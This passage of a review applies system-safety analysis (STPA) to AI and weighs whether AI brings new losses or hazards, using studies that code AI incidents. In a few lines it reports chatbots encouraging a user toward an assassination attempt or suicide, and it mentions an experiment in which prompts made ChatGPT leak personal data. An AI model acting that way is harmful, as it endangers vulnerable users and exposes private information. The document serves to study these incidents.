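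These mistakes seem to belong in a category between wrong requirements and broken parts. Whoever has authority over the robot can still write the system-level constraint that it must keep its distance from people. But they lack the chain of smaller requirements that normally leads from such a constraint to the code, because nobody can fully specify what a person looks like to a camera.

Leveson mentions AI only briefly in this article. She expects AI to worsen the existing problems of operators who supervise automation, such as confusion about the state of the system. This suggests that AI would lead to more failures of a known kind.

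### Snover's argument that only systems can be safe

Jeffrey Snover, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, thinks much of the debate about AI safety rests on a confusion. In *AI Safety Is a Category Error*, written after a STAMP workshop at MIT in March 2026, he argued that asking whether an AI model is safe is like asking what a number weighs, because a model is a component and only systems can be safe or unsafe.

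Snover compares a model to a hard disk. A hospital that keeps its patient records on a single disk has an unsafe system, but the same disk could be part of a much safer system that copies the records to data centres in different regions. Similarly, a model that can output only "hot dog" or "not hot dog" is harmless however clever it is, but the same model would be dangerous if it recommended diagnoses in a rural emergency room with no doctor. Snover wants engineers to stop waiting for a safe model and treat AI like any other imperfect part, by learning how it goes wrong, deciding whether that matters in the application, detecting it when it happens and limiting the effects.

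Much of this is standard system safety. Leveson points out that accidents can happen even when nothing breaks. On his blog, Fillingham, who worked on the coding-agent analysis, also applies this point to an AI agent and the tools, permissions and human oversight around it. Work on the model alone would not prevent such an accident.

Snover's examples favour his argument, though. The hot-dog system is harmless because its designer limited it to two outputs. An agent is useful because its outputs are open-ended, and a filter that passed only the safe ones would have to know which commands are safe in which context, which is much of what makes the task hard. The comparison with disks is also imperfect, because backups work only when parts fail independently. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistake on the same input, so using three of them as backups resembles Snover's own example of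 a badly designed backup, in which one hurricane can destroy two data centres in Miami.

The more serious problem is his first step, learning how the component goes wrong. Snover concedes that this step is the hardest, because a model, unlike a disk, doesn't come with a specification sheet. He also admits that the tools for detecting and containing a model's errors are immature. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, hold that assuring a high-risk computer system requires a near-complete understanding of how its critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for AI. They outline an approach based on trusting the AI parts as little as possible. This is a system-level answer, as Snover would want, but it rules out many of the things people hope to do with AI.

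Research on models therefore distracts less from system safety than Snover suggests, because it could supply the facts needed for his first step. Kroll and colleagues share most of his outlook but are more careful on this point. They hold that a model's robustness and its scores on safety tests are necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety.

A train's brake may be a better comparison than a disk. A limit on the train's stopping distance implies a minimum braking force, so an engineer can sensibly ask whether a particular brake provides it, even though no brake is safe in itself. Similarly, one can sensibly ask whether a model ever recommends a lethal dose. But the developer of a general-purpose model has to answer such questions without knowing which systems will use the model.

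### The case for a difference

The best-known list of differences comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency. Appendix B of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, contains 14 risks that are "new or increased" compared with traditional software. They fall into four groups:

- *Data.* AI depends on large and complex datasets. These may not represent the setting in which people use the system, and they can go out of date or lose touch with their original context.
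- *The model.* Changes during training can fundamentally alter how it performs. It may contain billions of decision points, a pre-trained model can add statistical uncertainty, and failure modes are harder to predict.
- *Testing and maintenance.* Models are opaque and results are hard to reproduce. Testing standards are underdeveloped, and engineers may not know what to test. Models need more frequent maintenance as the world drifts away from their data, and their side effects are hard to detect.
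- *Harm.* AI can threaten privacy by combining data, and the computing it requires affects the environment.

Twelve of the 14 risks, those in the first three groups, are either causes of bad behaviour or reasons why engineers fail to find those causes, so they belong with the loss scenarios. The two in the last group, leaks of private information and damage to the environment, are closer to losses, but the *STPA Handbook* includes both among its ordinary examples. None of the 14 is a hazardous state that only an AI system could be in. NIST does not separate the new risks from the increased ones, and the appendix cites no incidents or measurements, so it is best read as a set of hypotheses.

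Before NIST wrote the framework, the researchers Andrew Grotto, Gregory Falco and Iliana Maifeld-Carucci urged it to presume the opposite, that AI risks extend those of other technology "unless proven otherwise", according to Stanford HAI's *How Unique Are the Risks Posed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2021). Grotto's example was bias, which was a problem in credit scoring long before lenders used AI. He accepted some exceptions. Engineers can usually catalogue and patch a flaw in ordinary software, but a weakness in a learned model may be inherent in how it learned its task.

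Walsh and colleagues reduce the difference between AI and traditional software to three contrasts, which the housing-benefit example can illustrate:

| | Traditional software | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Structured data, such as an income figure in a form | Raw data, such as a scanned letter from an employer |
| How it represents knowledge | Explicit logic, such as "suspend if income exceeds the limit" | A statistical model |
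| Where the knowledge comes from | Rules that a programmer wrote | Patterns in past cases |

All three contrasts concern the inside of the control loop. Raw inputs change the feedback the controller receives. Statistical representation changes the controller's process model and control algorithm, and learning changes where both come from. STPA treats flaws in any of these as causes of unsafe control actions, so the SEI's contrasts, like most of NIST's list, predict a difference at the fourth level.

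The second contrast probably matters most to someone investigating an accident. The Mars lander's software held a value that recorded whether the craft had touched down, and engineers could work out how that value became wrong. A learned model may have no single value that means "this household is eligible". An investigator can still propose that the process model did not match reality but may have no way to confirm it. The National Academies similarly say that engineers cannot look inside a large model for gaps and errors. Such models also have difficulty detecting inputs unlike their training data, so they may give an answer where a conventional program would have rejected the input.

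AI components may also fail more often than other software. The National Academies note that an error rate of 5 per cent is excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, whereas safety standards call for failure rates below one in a billion for some critical subsystems. The comparison is loose, because the first figure is per image and the second is usually per hour of operation. Also, not every recognition error leads to an unsafe control action. A robot's camera takes many pictures of the same pedestrian, and the software may need to recognise the pedestrian in only some of them to brake in time. Still, the gap is so large that unsafe control actions would probably be more frequent unless the rest of the system compensated.

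These arguments distinguish machine learning from hand-written rules, which is not quite the distinction between AI and other software. Traditional credit scores are statistical models built from data, though few people would call them AI. An expert system made of hand-written rules is AI by many definitions, but its knowledge is explicit and nobody trained it. Any comparison of "AI" with "software" depends on how it classifies such systems.

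SEI (2026), a webcast announcement, states that AI introduces "novel safety and security risks" and recommends STPA, an older method, for analysing them. The two statements are compatible if the novelty lies in the scenarios rather than in the losses or hazards. The institute has also coded 100 AI incidents by loss and hazard, so the absence of a difference that its argument implies at those two levels can be checked.

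### Dobbe's use of Leveson's lessons

In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applies seven of Leveson's lessons to AI. He begins by saying that AI brings "new hazards, which lead to new forms of harm".

Dobbe's examples mostly show familiar harms with new causes. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the government wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud with the help of a system that classified them by risk. Many fell deep into debt and had to sell their homes. Dobbe analyses the case with four conditions for effective control. A controller needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe, and a model of the process it controls. The Dutch system acted on illegitimate inputs, had no safeguards, and contained nothing about how an accusation would affect a family. However, the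 losses were almost the same as those in the housing-benefit table, and a government can wrongly accuse families without AI.

Predictive policing is a similar case. Police make more arrests in the neighbourhoods they already patrol heavily, and developers may then use the arrest records to retrain the model used to decide where to patrol. The hazardous state, a neighbourhood with more policing than its crime justifies, existed long before the software, and the model adds another way to sustain it. "New hazards" is a reasonable description if it means that software now makes decisions in areas where it previously had no role, but these examples do not show that AI produces hazardous states that nothing else can.

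Dobbe's stronger contribution concerns requirements. Because no physical material limits software, people are tempted to keep adding functions until nobody understands what it should or should not do. Leveson calls this "the curse of flexibility". Dobbe regards large language models as an extreme case and calls them unsafe by design. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron, because a safety goal makes sense only for a particular system in a particular setting, and a general-purpose model is not tied to either.

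Dobbe's argument starts from the same premise as Snover's, and both say that a reliable component is not enough for safety. Dobbe adds that it is not always necessary either. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots receive fresh measurements and know how to respond. Snover tells engineers to build safe systems around the models they have, while Dobbe thinks that in many safety-critical settings they should use something simpler.

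Dobbe expects some difficulty in applying system-safety methods to AI. The flexibility that makes requirements hard to write also makes it hard to draw a control structure or describe a process model. Some researchers, including Hong (2025) in *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, propose modified forms of STPA.

### What each position predicts

A loss or hazard that analysts could describe only by mentioning AI would be strong evidence against implementation independence. Failing to foresee a hazard would not be such evidence, though many unforeseen hazards involving general-purpose agents would confirm the argument's limit. At the third level, AI cannot add a fifth kind of unsafe control action because the existing four are exhaustive, but it could still act on different processes, in different contexts or at different rates. Claims about loss scenarios need a comparison with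 other software, because wrong requirements and bad data also cause accidents in systems without AI.

Most of these writers did not sort their claims by level, so several of the entries below are inferences from their arguments.

| Position | Losses | Hazards | Unsafe control actions | Loss scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation independence, with fixed functions | No difference | No difference | Same kinds, perhaps at different rates | May differ |
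| Implementation independence, with a general-purpose agent | No new kinds | None specific to AI, but analysts miss more of them | Actions on processes that nobody listed | May differ |
| Leveson | No difference | No difference | More of them where operators supervise AI | Mostly requirements errors, as in other software |
| Snover | Depend on the system and not the model | Depend on the system and not the model | Depend on which outputs the system allows | Erratic errors that are hard to predict or detect |
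| Grotto, Falco and Maifeld-Carucci | Extensions of known losses | Extensions of known hazards | No specific prediction | Mostly familiar, with exceptions such as flaws that no patch can remove |
| NIST | Greater harm to privacy and the environment | No specific prediction | No specific prediction | New or more frequent causes in data, models and testing |
| Walsh and colleagues | No difference | No difference | No specific prediction | New causes from raw inputs, statistical models and learning |
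| Dobbe | New forms of harm | New hazards | Same four kinds | Requirements flaws, at their worst in general-purpose models |

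## One hundred AI incidents coded by loss and hazard

Incident reports usually describe what someone lost and the state the system was in beforehand, so researchers can use them to test the prediction that AI brings no new losses or hazards. The most direct test comes from the SEI, which later ran the drone exercise. In *Applications of CAST to Understand and Mitigate Risks in AI Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Davison (2025) sorted 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database by loss and hazard. They found seven losses and 14 hazards, and concluded that none of them are specific to AI, although unsafe control actions, scenarios and solutions may be.

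The US Department of Defense funded the study, which is a set of slides, not a full paper. It first appeared in March 2025, and Walsh and Schulker (2025) issued a second version in September with the same title and findings.

### Selecting the incidents

The researchers considered three public collections and chose the AI Incident Database, which aims to record only harms and near harms from AI. They did not use MITRE ATLAS, which records attacks on AI systems, or AIAAIC, which covers algorithms and automation as well as AI. AIAAIC might have supplied some ordinary software failures for comparison.

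They also filtered incidents using labels from CSET, the Georgetown research centre, so they could use only incidents that its annotators had already classified. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reports that the database held more than 750 incidents in 2024, of which 214 had CSET classifications.

From this pool, Walsh and colleagues kept incidents in which AI played a meaningful role. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) gives CSET's definition of AI, which covers machine learning and other recent techniques but not statistical formulas, hand-written rules or traditional automation. The definition excludes, for example, an equation that American doctors used for decades to estimate kidney function, even though Hoffmann and Frase accept that the equation was directly linked to harm. The equation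 included a multiplier for race and underestimated the risk to Black patients.

Some systems are hard to classify as AI or not AI. The AI Incident Database's instructions tell annotators to answer "maybe" if they can't distinguish an AI from an automated or rule-based system. The SEI's slides list only "yes" and "no", and don't explain what happened to the doubtful cases.

The remaining filter kept incidents that involved tangible harm or a near miss. CSET considers harm tangible if an outsider could observe and verify it. This includes physical injury (even scraped skin), financial loss, and damage to objects, infrastructure or the natural environment. A near miss is an event in which only luck or an unusual intervention prevented such harm.

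Hoffmann and Frase give the example of a self-driving car that fails to detect a red light when the sun is at a certain angle. If the car drives through the light and hits a pedestrian, the harm is tangible. If the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, the event is a near miss. If the junction is empty, the event is neither, and the SEI would have left it out. In STPA all three cases involve the same hazard, a car in a junction when it does not have right of way, because a hazard is a state that would lead to a loss in the worst case. The filter therefore removes events in which a system was in a dangerous state but nobody was nearby. This probably has little effect on a list of hazards, but it would distort any estimate of how often each hazard occurs.

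Walsh and colleagues included both physical and non-physical systems. They list no filter for whether the AI's behaviour contributed to the harm, though CSET records this in a separate field. In 2017, for example, a driverless metro train in Delhi ran into a wall because staff had not applied the brakes after a maintenance check. The crash might pass the SEI's filters, although CSET does not count it as an AI harm because the train's AI had nothing to do with it. If the 100 incidents include many such cases, they will resemble ordinary accidents more closely than AI failures do. It is also unclear from the slides whether exactly 100 incidents passed the filters or the researchers chose 100 from a larger number.

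### Seven losses and 14 hazards

Death or injury and damage to property were the most common losses. Loss of freedom and loss of income or benefits were also common. Each pair arose mainly in particular kinds of system and had its own typical hazards:

| Losses | Systems in which they mainly occurred | Common hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Life or injury (L1), property (L2) | Mobile systems, and also medical decision support | Failure to maintain minimum separation (H1) |
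| Freedom (L3), income or benefits (L4) | Social, judicial and workplace decision support | Administering sanctions (H2), withholding benefits (H3) |

The slides show the other three losses, the other 11 hazards and all the counts only in charts, and no readable list could be found. The Software Engineering Institute's descriptions of its October 2025 podcast and April 2026 webcast on STPA for AI do not list them either, so it is unclear, for example, how much more common injuries were than lost income.

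In the table, losses seem to depend mainly on what a system is for. Vehicles and robots can hit the people and objects they move among, while courts, employers and welfare offices use AI in decisions about liberty and money. Medical decision support is the most informative entry because it is non-physical in CSET's sense but is listed with deaths and injuries. It supports Walsh and colleagues' conclusion that both physical and non-physical AI systems can produce losses.

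The hazards for physical systems are familiar. Failure to maintain minimum separation is the *STPA Handbook*'s aviation example, and it was also the delivery robot's first hazard. The two hazards for decision systems are less satisfactory, because a hazard should be a state, and "withholding benefits" is something a controller does. In the housing-benefit example, the hazard was that an eligible household was without its benefit, and the control action was suspending the payment. The SEI's closer analysis of a health-care algorithm has the same problem, because it describes the hazard and the algorithm's part in the loss in almost the same words.

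Rewriting these hazards as states would be easy, and the new versions would not mention AI either, so the mistake has little effect on the conclusion about hazards. It does make the contrast with unsafe control actions harder to accept, because "The system withholds a benefit from someone who is entitled to it" is an unsafe control action that a clerk or a conventional program could also take.

The results for the 100 incidents cover only losses and hazards, so the suggestion that unsafe control actions may be specific to AI is still a hypothesis. After analysing the health-care algorithm, Walsh and colleagues add that certain unsafe control actions and scenarios recur across AI systems, but these could be just as common in other software. Their division between familiar losses and possibly new causes fits the view in Leveson's *A Powerful New Approach to Safety Engineering* (2024) that new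 causes of losses are appearing, especially where systems use software and autonomy.

### Losses that the filters remove

The tangible-harm filter affects non-physical systems most. CSET treats three kinds of intangible harm as of special interest: harmful content such as misinformation, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic such as race, and violations of rights or democratic norms. These harms are typical of software that produces scores, rankings, text or images, and an incident that involves only these harms does not pass the filter.

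Hoffmann and Frase describe two such cases. Google's advertising system showed advertisements for criminal-record checks more often when people searched for names common among Black Americans. People have also used AI to make pornographic images of others without their consent, which damages victims' reputations and mental health. Stakeholders would surely find both unacceptable, which would make them losses in STPA. But the SEI's method would have included them only if they had also caused or nearly caused an injury, a financial loss or physical damage.

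Loss of freedom is also a surprising entry on the SEI's list, because it is not one of CSET's categories of tangible harm and CSET counts harm to civil liberties as intangible. If police wrongly arrested a man because of a face-recognition error, the case would probably have entered the sample only if he had also lost money or been injured, or come close to either. Loss of freedom was still one of the four most common losses, so its share among AI incidents in general may be larger than in this sample.

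Concentrating on tangible harm had a good reason behind it, because Hoffmann and Frase report that CSET's annotators disagreed more often about whether intangible harm had occurred. In one of their cases, an AI-controlled camera at a Scottish football match repeatedly mistook an official's bald head for the ball and missed the play. Some people would say the viewers were disappointed, while others might say that the official or the fans suffered emotional distress. The filter makes the sample more consistent but less representative.

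The missing incidents might not have changed the conclusion. Discrimination and forged sexual images both existed before machine learning, so they do not look like losses that only AI can cause. But the SEI's 100 incidents provide no evidence about them, and claims like Dobbe's that AI brings new forms of harm often concern harms of this type.

The sample is also getting old. In MIT's analysis of the whole database, systems for generating images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents, after a steep rise since 2022. The share of incidents involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A new sample would probably contain many more victims of fraud, whose financial losses would pass the filter. It would also contain more incidents with general-purpose agents, the systems for which analysts are most likely to have missed a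 hazard. A study published in early 2025 could have included few of these incidents.

### What 100 incidents can rule out

Walsh and colleagues emphasise that the same losses and hazards recur across the 100 incidents. Some recurrence is inevitable with so few categories. If each incident involves at least one of 14 hazards, at least one hazard must occur eight or more times, however varied the incidents are. The length of the list also depends on how broadly the analysts defined each category. "Failure to maintain minimum separation" covers both a car hitting a cyclist and a robot arm hitting a factory worker, which a different team might have listed separately.

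The institute's drone exercise shows how this can vary. In the lists given by Walsh and colleagues, one team counted false alarms and missed intruders as two hazards, while the other combined them as a failure to collect and report mission data accurately. The first team listed seven hazards and the second six. Neither way of dividing them is wrong, so the number 14 means little in itself.

Knowing when new hazards stopped appearing would be more useful. If the fourteenth and last hazard first appeared in the fortieth incident, the list is probably close to complete for incidents of this type, but if it first appeared in the ninety-eighth, there are probably more hazards to find.

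A sample of 100 can also miss rare hazards. If a hazard that occurs only with AI is present in 3 per cent of incidents, the chance that 100 randomly chosen incidents include no example is 0.97 to the power of 100, or about 5 per cent. If it is present in 1 per cent, the chance is about 37 per cent. Finding no AI-specific hazard would therefore be fairly good evidence against one that occurs in more than about 3 per cent of incidents, but much weaker evidence against anything rarer. A hazard present in 3 per cent of the roughly 1,470 incidents in the database by April 2026 would appear in about 44 of them. The calculation assumes that the sample is random and that the analysts would recognise such a hazard, even though the rules of STPA require them to describe it without mentioning AI.

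Whether Walsh and colleagues would recognise it depends on how reliably they coded the incidents. CSET double-checked only the labels that Walsh and colleagues used as filters. The team sorted the incidents into losses and hazards themselves, and the slides include no measure of agreement between coders. This matters most for decision systems, where one coder might classify a wrongful arrest as a sanction and another might code it as a hazard involving false information in a police database. A second team could check the reliability by coding the same 100 incidents without seeing the first team's results.

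The more basic problem is that "not AI-specific" is a claim about other software, which the study's filters were designed to exclude. The claim therefore needs outside evidence, and how much depends on what it means. If it means only that each loss and hazard can also occur without AI, one example of each is enough. Conventional flight-control software contributed to the two Boeing 737 Max crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, and an aircraft too close to the ground is a failure of minimum separation. The kidney equation is an example for non-physical systems, because a patient whose risk it underestimates may not receive the care they need. Examples for the other hazards are probably not hard to find, but looking for them would require the full list.

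### The same categories in different proportions

Single examples cannot show whether AI and other software cause the same problems equally often. The table below uses invented counts to illustrate how the frequencies might differ, as if researchers had assigned one main hazard to each of 100 AI incidents and 100 incidents with other software.

| Main hazard (all counts invented) | AI | Other software |
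|---|---:|---:|
| Minimum separation not maintained | 50 | 10 |
| Sanction wrongly imposed | 20 | 20 |
| Benefit wrongly withheld | 15 | 40 |
| Any other hazard | 15 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Every named hazard occurs in both the AI incidents and the other software incidents, but the proportions are very different. Half of the AI incidents involve something getting too close to something else, compared with a tenth of the other software incidents. A regulator with a limited budget would have good reason to treat the two groups differently.

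Even a real difference of this size would not show that AI fails differently. Perhaps developers use AI mainly in cars and robots, where collisions are the main danger, and use conventional software mainly in payroll and benefit systems. A fairer comparison would use systems that do the same job, such as learned and rule-based models for deciding housing benefit.

Proportions of incidents also don't measure failure rates. Suppose the invented table recorded every incident in a year, and other software made 40 times as many benefit decisions as AI. AI would account for 15 of the 55 wrongly withheld benefits, but it would have made this mistake 15 times as often per decision as other software.

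## What other reviews of AI incidents show about physical and non-physical systems

The SEI's losses and hazards came from one team using one set of definitions. Other researchers have sorted AI incidents without STPA, and their results show whether the same losses appear under different categories. These reviews are less useful for hazards, because they recorded the harm and sometimes its cause, but not the system's state between the cause and the harm.

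### CSET's counts

CSET's annotators count an event as AI harm only if it has four elements, which the AI Incident Database lists as an entity, a harm event or issue that the entity experienced, an AI system, and a direct link between the harm and that system's behaviour. The Delhi crash, in which a driverless train hit a wall, does not count because it lacks that link.

From June 2022 to June 2024, CSET applied its harm taxonomy to nearly 300 incidents, and then stopped. Anyone who wants to repeat the SEI's study with newer incidents will have to label them first.

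The database's charts show 82 of the labelled incidents in information and communication (59 of which met CSET's definition of AI harm), 35 in arts and entertainment (19), and 28 in transport and storage (21). Most of the labelled incidents came from sectors where software mainly handles information. But sector is only a rough guide to whether a system was physical, since a delivery company can use AI to plan routes as well as to steer vans.

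The field for physical objects would be a better guide, but the charts show it separately from the other fields, so they don't show which harms go with which kind of system. A researcher could download the complete database and cross-tabulate harms with the kind of system.

Counts by type of harm are available from CSET's first, smaller taxonomy. The AI Incident Database lists these as the most common types:

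- harm to social or political systems (19 incidents)
- psychological harm (18)
- harm to physical health or safety (17)
- harm to civil liberties (16)
- financial harm (12)

Only physical and financial harm would clearly count as tangible under the later taxonomy. The numbers are small, but a filter for tangible harm appears to exclude a large part of the database.

### Six mechanisms of harm

In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) identified six mechanisms of harm from CSET's annotated incidents. She then checked them against a random sample of 200 incidents, because CSET had not chosen the original incidents at random and the database had grown by more than half since 2023. The table gives examples from her report for each kind of system.

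| Mechanism | Physical system | Non-physical system |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by design: the developer builds the system to do harm | Weapons that navigate to a target by themselves | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse: a user turns the system to harm against the developer's wishes | None given | Voice-cloning software that forum users used to fake hateful speech by celebrities |
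| Attack on the AI system | Flaws in Tesla's Autopilot that could make a car swerve into oncoming traffic (shown in an experiment) | Prompts that made ChatGPT reveal phone numbers and addresses from its training data (also an experiment) |
| AI failure: an error, malfunction, decline in performance or bias | Fatal crashes of cars with driver assistance | At least eleven wrongful arrests after mistakes in face recognition |
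| Failure of human oversight | Drivers who stop watching the road while the car steers | Reviewers who accepted a program's implausible accusations of cheating |
| Integration harm: a working system does damage in the setting where people use it | None given | A scheduling program that left Starbucks staff with unpredictable hours |

Four of the six mechanisms occur in both kinds of system. The other two appear in only one kind, probably because of the examples Hoffmann chose. A driverless taxi that stops as designed and blocks a fire engine would count as integration harm, and somebody could misuse a delivery robot by loading it with explosives.

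The two examples show how oversight can fail differently in physical and non-physical systems. American investigators found many crashes in which the car's automation had handed control back to the driver less than a second before impact, which left the driver no time to correct the machine. The cheating accusations came from voice-recognition software that a testing company used on an English exam for immigrants to the United Kingdom. Over three years the software flagged 97 per cent of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, but they still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the government cancelled thousands of visas. The staff had much more time than the drivers, but Hoffmann thinks they probably trusted the software too much.

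AI failure was the most common mechanism, contributing to 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had built a model to do harm or misused an existing one, because outsiders rarely know which model was involved. She does not report how many of the 200 involved physical systems.

In STPA terms, most of these mechanisms are broad types of loss scenario. They are too broad to settle whether AI failures have causes that other software failures don't, since "AI failure" covers everything from a biased training set to a coding mistake. One of Hoffmann's examples involves errors that a conventional program could also contain. The state of Arkansas used an algorithm to allocate hours of home care to disabled people. The algorithm handled diabetes and cerebral palsy wrongly and miscalculated the hours of more than 19 per cent of recipients. Neither the state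 nor the vendor noticed until a lawsuit forced them to check.

### How systems without a body contribute to deaths

Whether an AI system has a physical body seems to matter most when the loss is death. For *Death by AI*, a conference paper published in April 2026, Tuovinen searched the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD's monitor in April 2025 for fatal and near-fatal incidents. Tuovinen sorted the results alone and describes the findings as tentative.

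Robots, including vehicles, were by far the largest group, with more than 50 incidents. Well over 30 were fatal accidents involving autonomous vehicles, most of them Teslas, and about 15 involved military systems. The paper gives no totals for the other groups, so readers can't calculate from it what share of the deaths involved chatbots or decision systems.

The figure for robots is also too high as a count of AI incidents. Industrial robots usually follow conventional programs, and surgeons operate surgical robots by remote control. In many of the Tesla crashes nobody knows whether Autopilot was on, and people made the decision to attack in almost all the military cases. These doubtful entries are still informative, because a robot that follows fixed instructions can kill a worker just as one with a learned model can, as implementation independence predicts for losses and hazards.

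Tuovinen found four routes by which software with no body may have contributed to a death:

- *Essential services.* Software withholds help or sends it to the wrong place. The cases include a ranking of patients waiting for liver transplants, a program that set staffing levels in care homes, and a gunfire detector involved in a police operation in which a teenager was killed.
- *Hazardous guidance.* People have died while following directions from a navigation app. In another case, which rests on anecdotal evidence, a family went to hospital after eating poisonous mushrooms that an AI-generated foraging guide had led them to pick.
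- *Recommendations.* Social media platforms allegedly promoted content that influenced people who later died by accident or suicide, or who carried out terrorist attacks.
- *Conversation.* A chatbot encouraged a man who then tried to assassinate Queen Elizabeth II. In two other cases, people suspected that a chatbot had driven a user to suicide.

In each case the software affects the world through a person, such as a doctor, a police officer, a driver or the victim. The hazards are easy to state without mentioning AI. One is "a patient is without urgent treatment". Another is "a person has false information about which mushrooms are safe", which could also result from a foraging guide written by a careless human.

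However, the evidence that AI caused the harm is weaker in these cases than in a car crash. A suicide usually has several causes, and Tuovinen points out that a few reports are not enough to establish that an algorithm was one of them. AI's role in some of the cases involving essential services is also unclear.

Reports about chatbots have increased since that search. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, looked for conversations with American users in which a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, both about suicides, and 12 for 2025.

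### Two larger samples

The wider reviews include incidents in which nobody died. *SoK*, a 2024 paper by May, Krüger and Leich, began with about 2,400 entries from four databases and kept 240 incidents from 2014 to 2023 that threatened safety, security or both. One author selected and labelled the incidents. The sample ends before AI agents came into wide use, so it is best treated as a historical record.

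May and colleagues used software to group the incidents by the type of system involved. Combining their groups according to whether the system has a body produces a clear pattern:

| Type of system | Safety only | Security only | Both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Road vehicles | 76 | 0 | 3 |
| Other robots | 21 | 0 | 3 |
| Aircraft and drones | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All other systems | 31 | 62 | 40 |
| Total | 132 | 62 | 46 |

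Physical systems account for 101 of the 132 incidents that concerned safety alone, or 77 per cent, but only six of the other 108. The harms also differ. The safety incidents included 30 with deaths, 26 with injuries and nine with substantial economic loss. The sources did not specify any harm for 38 of the 62 security incidents, and the rest mainly led to loss of privacy, data breaches and economic loss, with six cases of each.

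The incidents also differed in origin. May and colleagues attributed 123 of the 132 safety incidents to misbehaviour by the system and only nine to misuse, while they attributed 31 security incidents to each. In this sample, physical systems mostly caused harm by malfunctioning, while non-physical systems often did so because someone intended the harm. Part of this pattern follows from the definitions, because an incident counts as a security incident only if it involves an unauthorised party or a weakness that such a party could exploit.

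Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, covered far more incidents but recorded less about the harm. They downloaded all 874 incidents that the AI Incident Database held on 13 January 2025 and labelled them with types of failure that software developers had described in interviews. An incident could have several labels:

| Type of failure | Incidents | Share of 874 |
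|---|---:|---:|
| Unreliable or fragile model | 440 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 283 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 270 | 30.9% |
| Malicious use | 242 | 27.7% |
| Problems in the data used to adapt a model | 66 | 7.6% |
| Poor data management | 27 | 3.1% |
| Leaks of private data from the model | 18 | 2.1% |
| Problems in the original training data | 4 | 0.5% |

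Two people labelled each incident independently. After a trial on 100 incidents, their agreement reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.71, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This makes the labels more trustworthy than one person's would be, but the categories do not correspond to losses. For example, a self-driving car that runs a red light counts as unreliable whether or not it hits anyone.

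Gao and colleagues also estimated that 20 per cent of the incidents involved safety-critical systems, meaning those whose failure could cause death, major property damage or environmental harm, while 45 per cent of May and colleagues' incidents involved physical systems. The measures differ because a diagnostic program can be safety-critical without being a physical system. Still, much of the gap probably comes from selection, since collecting only threats to safety and security will turn up many incidents involving cars, whereas the whole database mostly covers software that handles words and pictures.

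### Losses that need no injury or damage

The reviews confirm the four most common losses on the SEI's list. Deaths, injuries and financial losses appear in the counts, and wrongful arrests and cuts in benefits appear among Hoffmann's cases. The reviews also record losses that would not have been enough to bring an incident into the SEI's sample:

- *Privacy.* May and colleagues found 11 incidents with a loss of privacy and a further six data breaches.
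- *Dignity.* Hoffmann reports dozens of entries about fake sexual images, which overwhelmingly harm women and girls.
- *Equal treatment.* The AI Incident Database's charts show 43 incidents with different treatment by race and 21 by sex. Of these, 37 and 18 met CSET's definition of AI harm.

Later classification schemes have tried to cover more types of harm. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate each incident for 13 types: ten from CSET's taxonomy, plus psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to people's knowledge) and child sexual exploitation. The AI Incident Database's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* notes that MIT's separate taxonomy of risks, by contrast, had no specific categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage, because it classified types of risk and not types of harm.

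Some harms don't occur as separate events, so incident databases rarely contain them. Hoffmann mentions the energy that AI consumes, the effect on education when students rely on it too much, and the effect of AI companions on human relationships. An analyst could still list any of these as a loss.

### Reported incidents and actual frequency

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024 and fewer than 100 a year until 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD's monitor recorded a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that even the figures for past years are provisional.

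Mengesha and colleagues explain that a raw count of incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use AI, and how often that use leads to harm. These totals therefore do not show that AI became more dangerous.

Self-driving cars are a rare case where news-based incident counts can be checked against better records. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles to report every collision within ten days and their vehicles' mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these collision reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four vehicle incidents a month, while the state had up to 22 collisions.

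The two series were only weakly correlated, at 0.123 on a scale where 1 would mean that they rose and fell in exact proportion. Allowing for late reporting raised the correlation only to 0.199, which was not statistically significant. The comparison is a little unfair to the database, which also includes Teslas under a driver's supervision and some vehicles outside California. But its vehicle records are probably among its best, because crashes happen in public at a known time and place.

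Abraham and colleagues could also divide vehicle incidents by miles driven. The number of incidents stayed flat between December 2020 and November 2024. Incidents per million miles appeared to fall, but the fall could easily be due to chance. Non-physical systems seldom have a measure of use comparable to mileage. For deepfakes, the team had to estimate use from the popularity of eight programs on GitHub, a site where developers share code.

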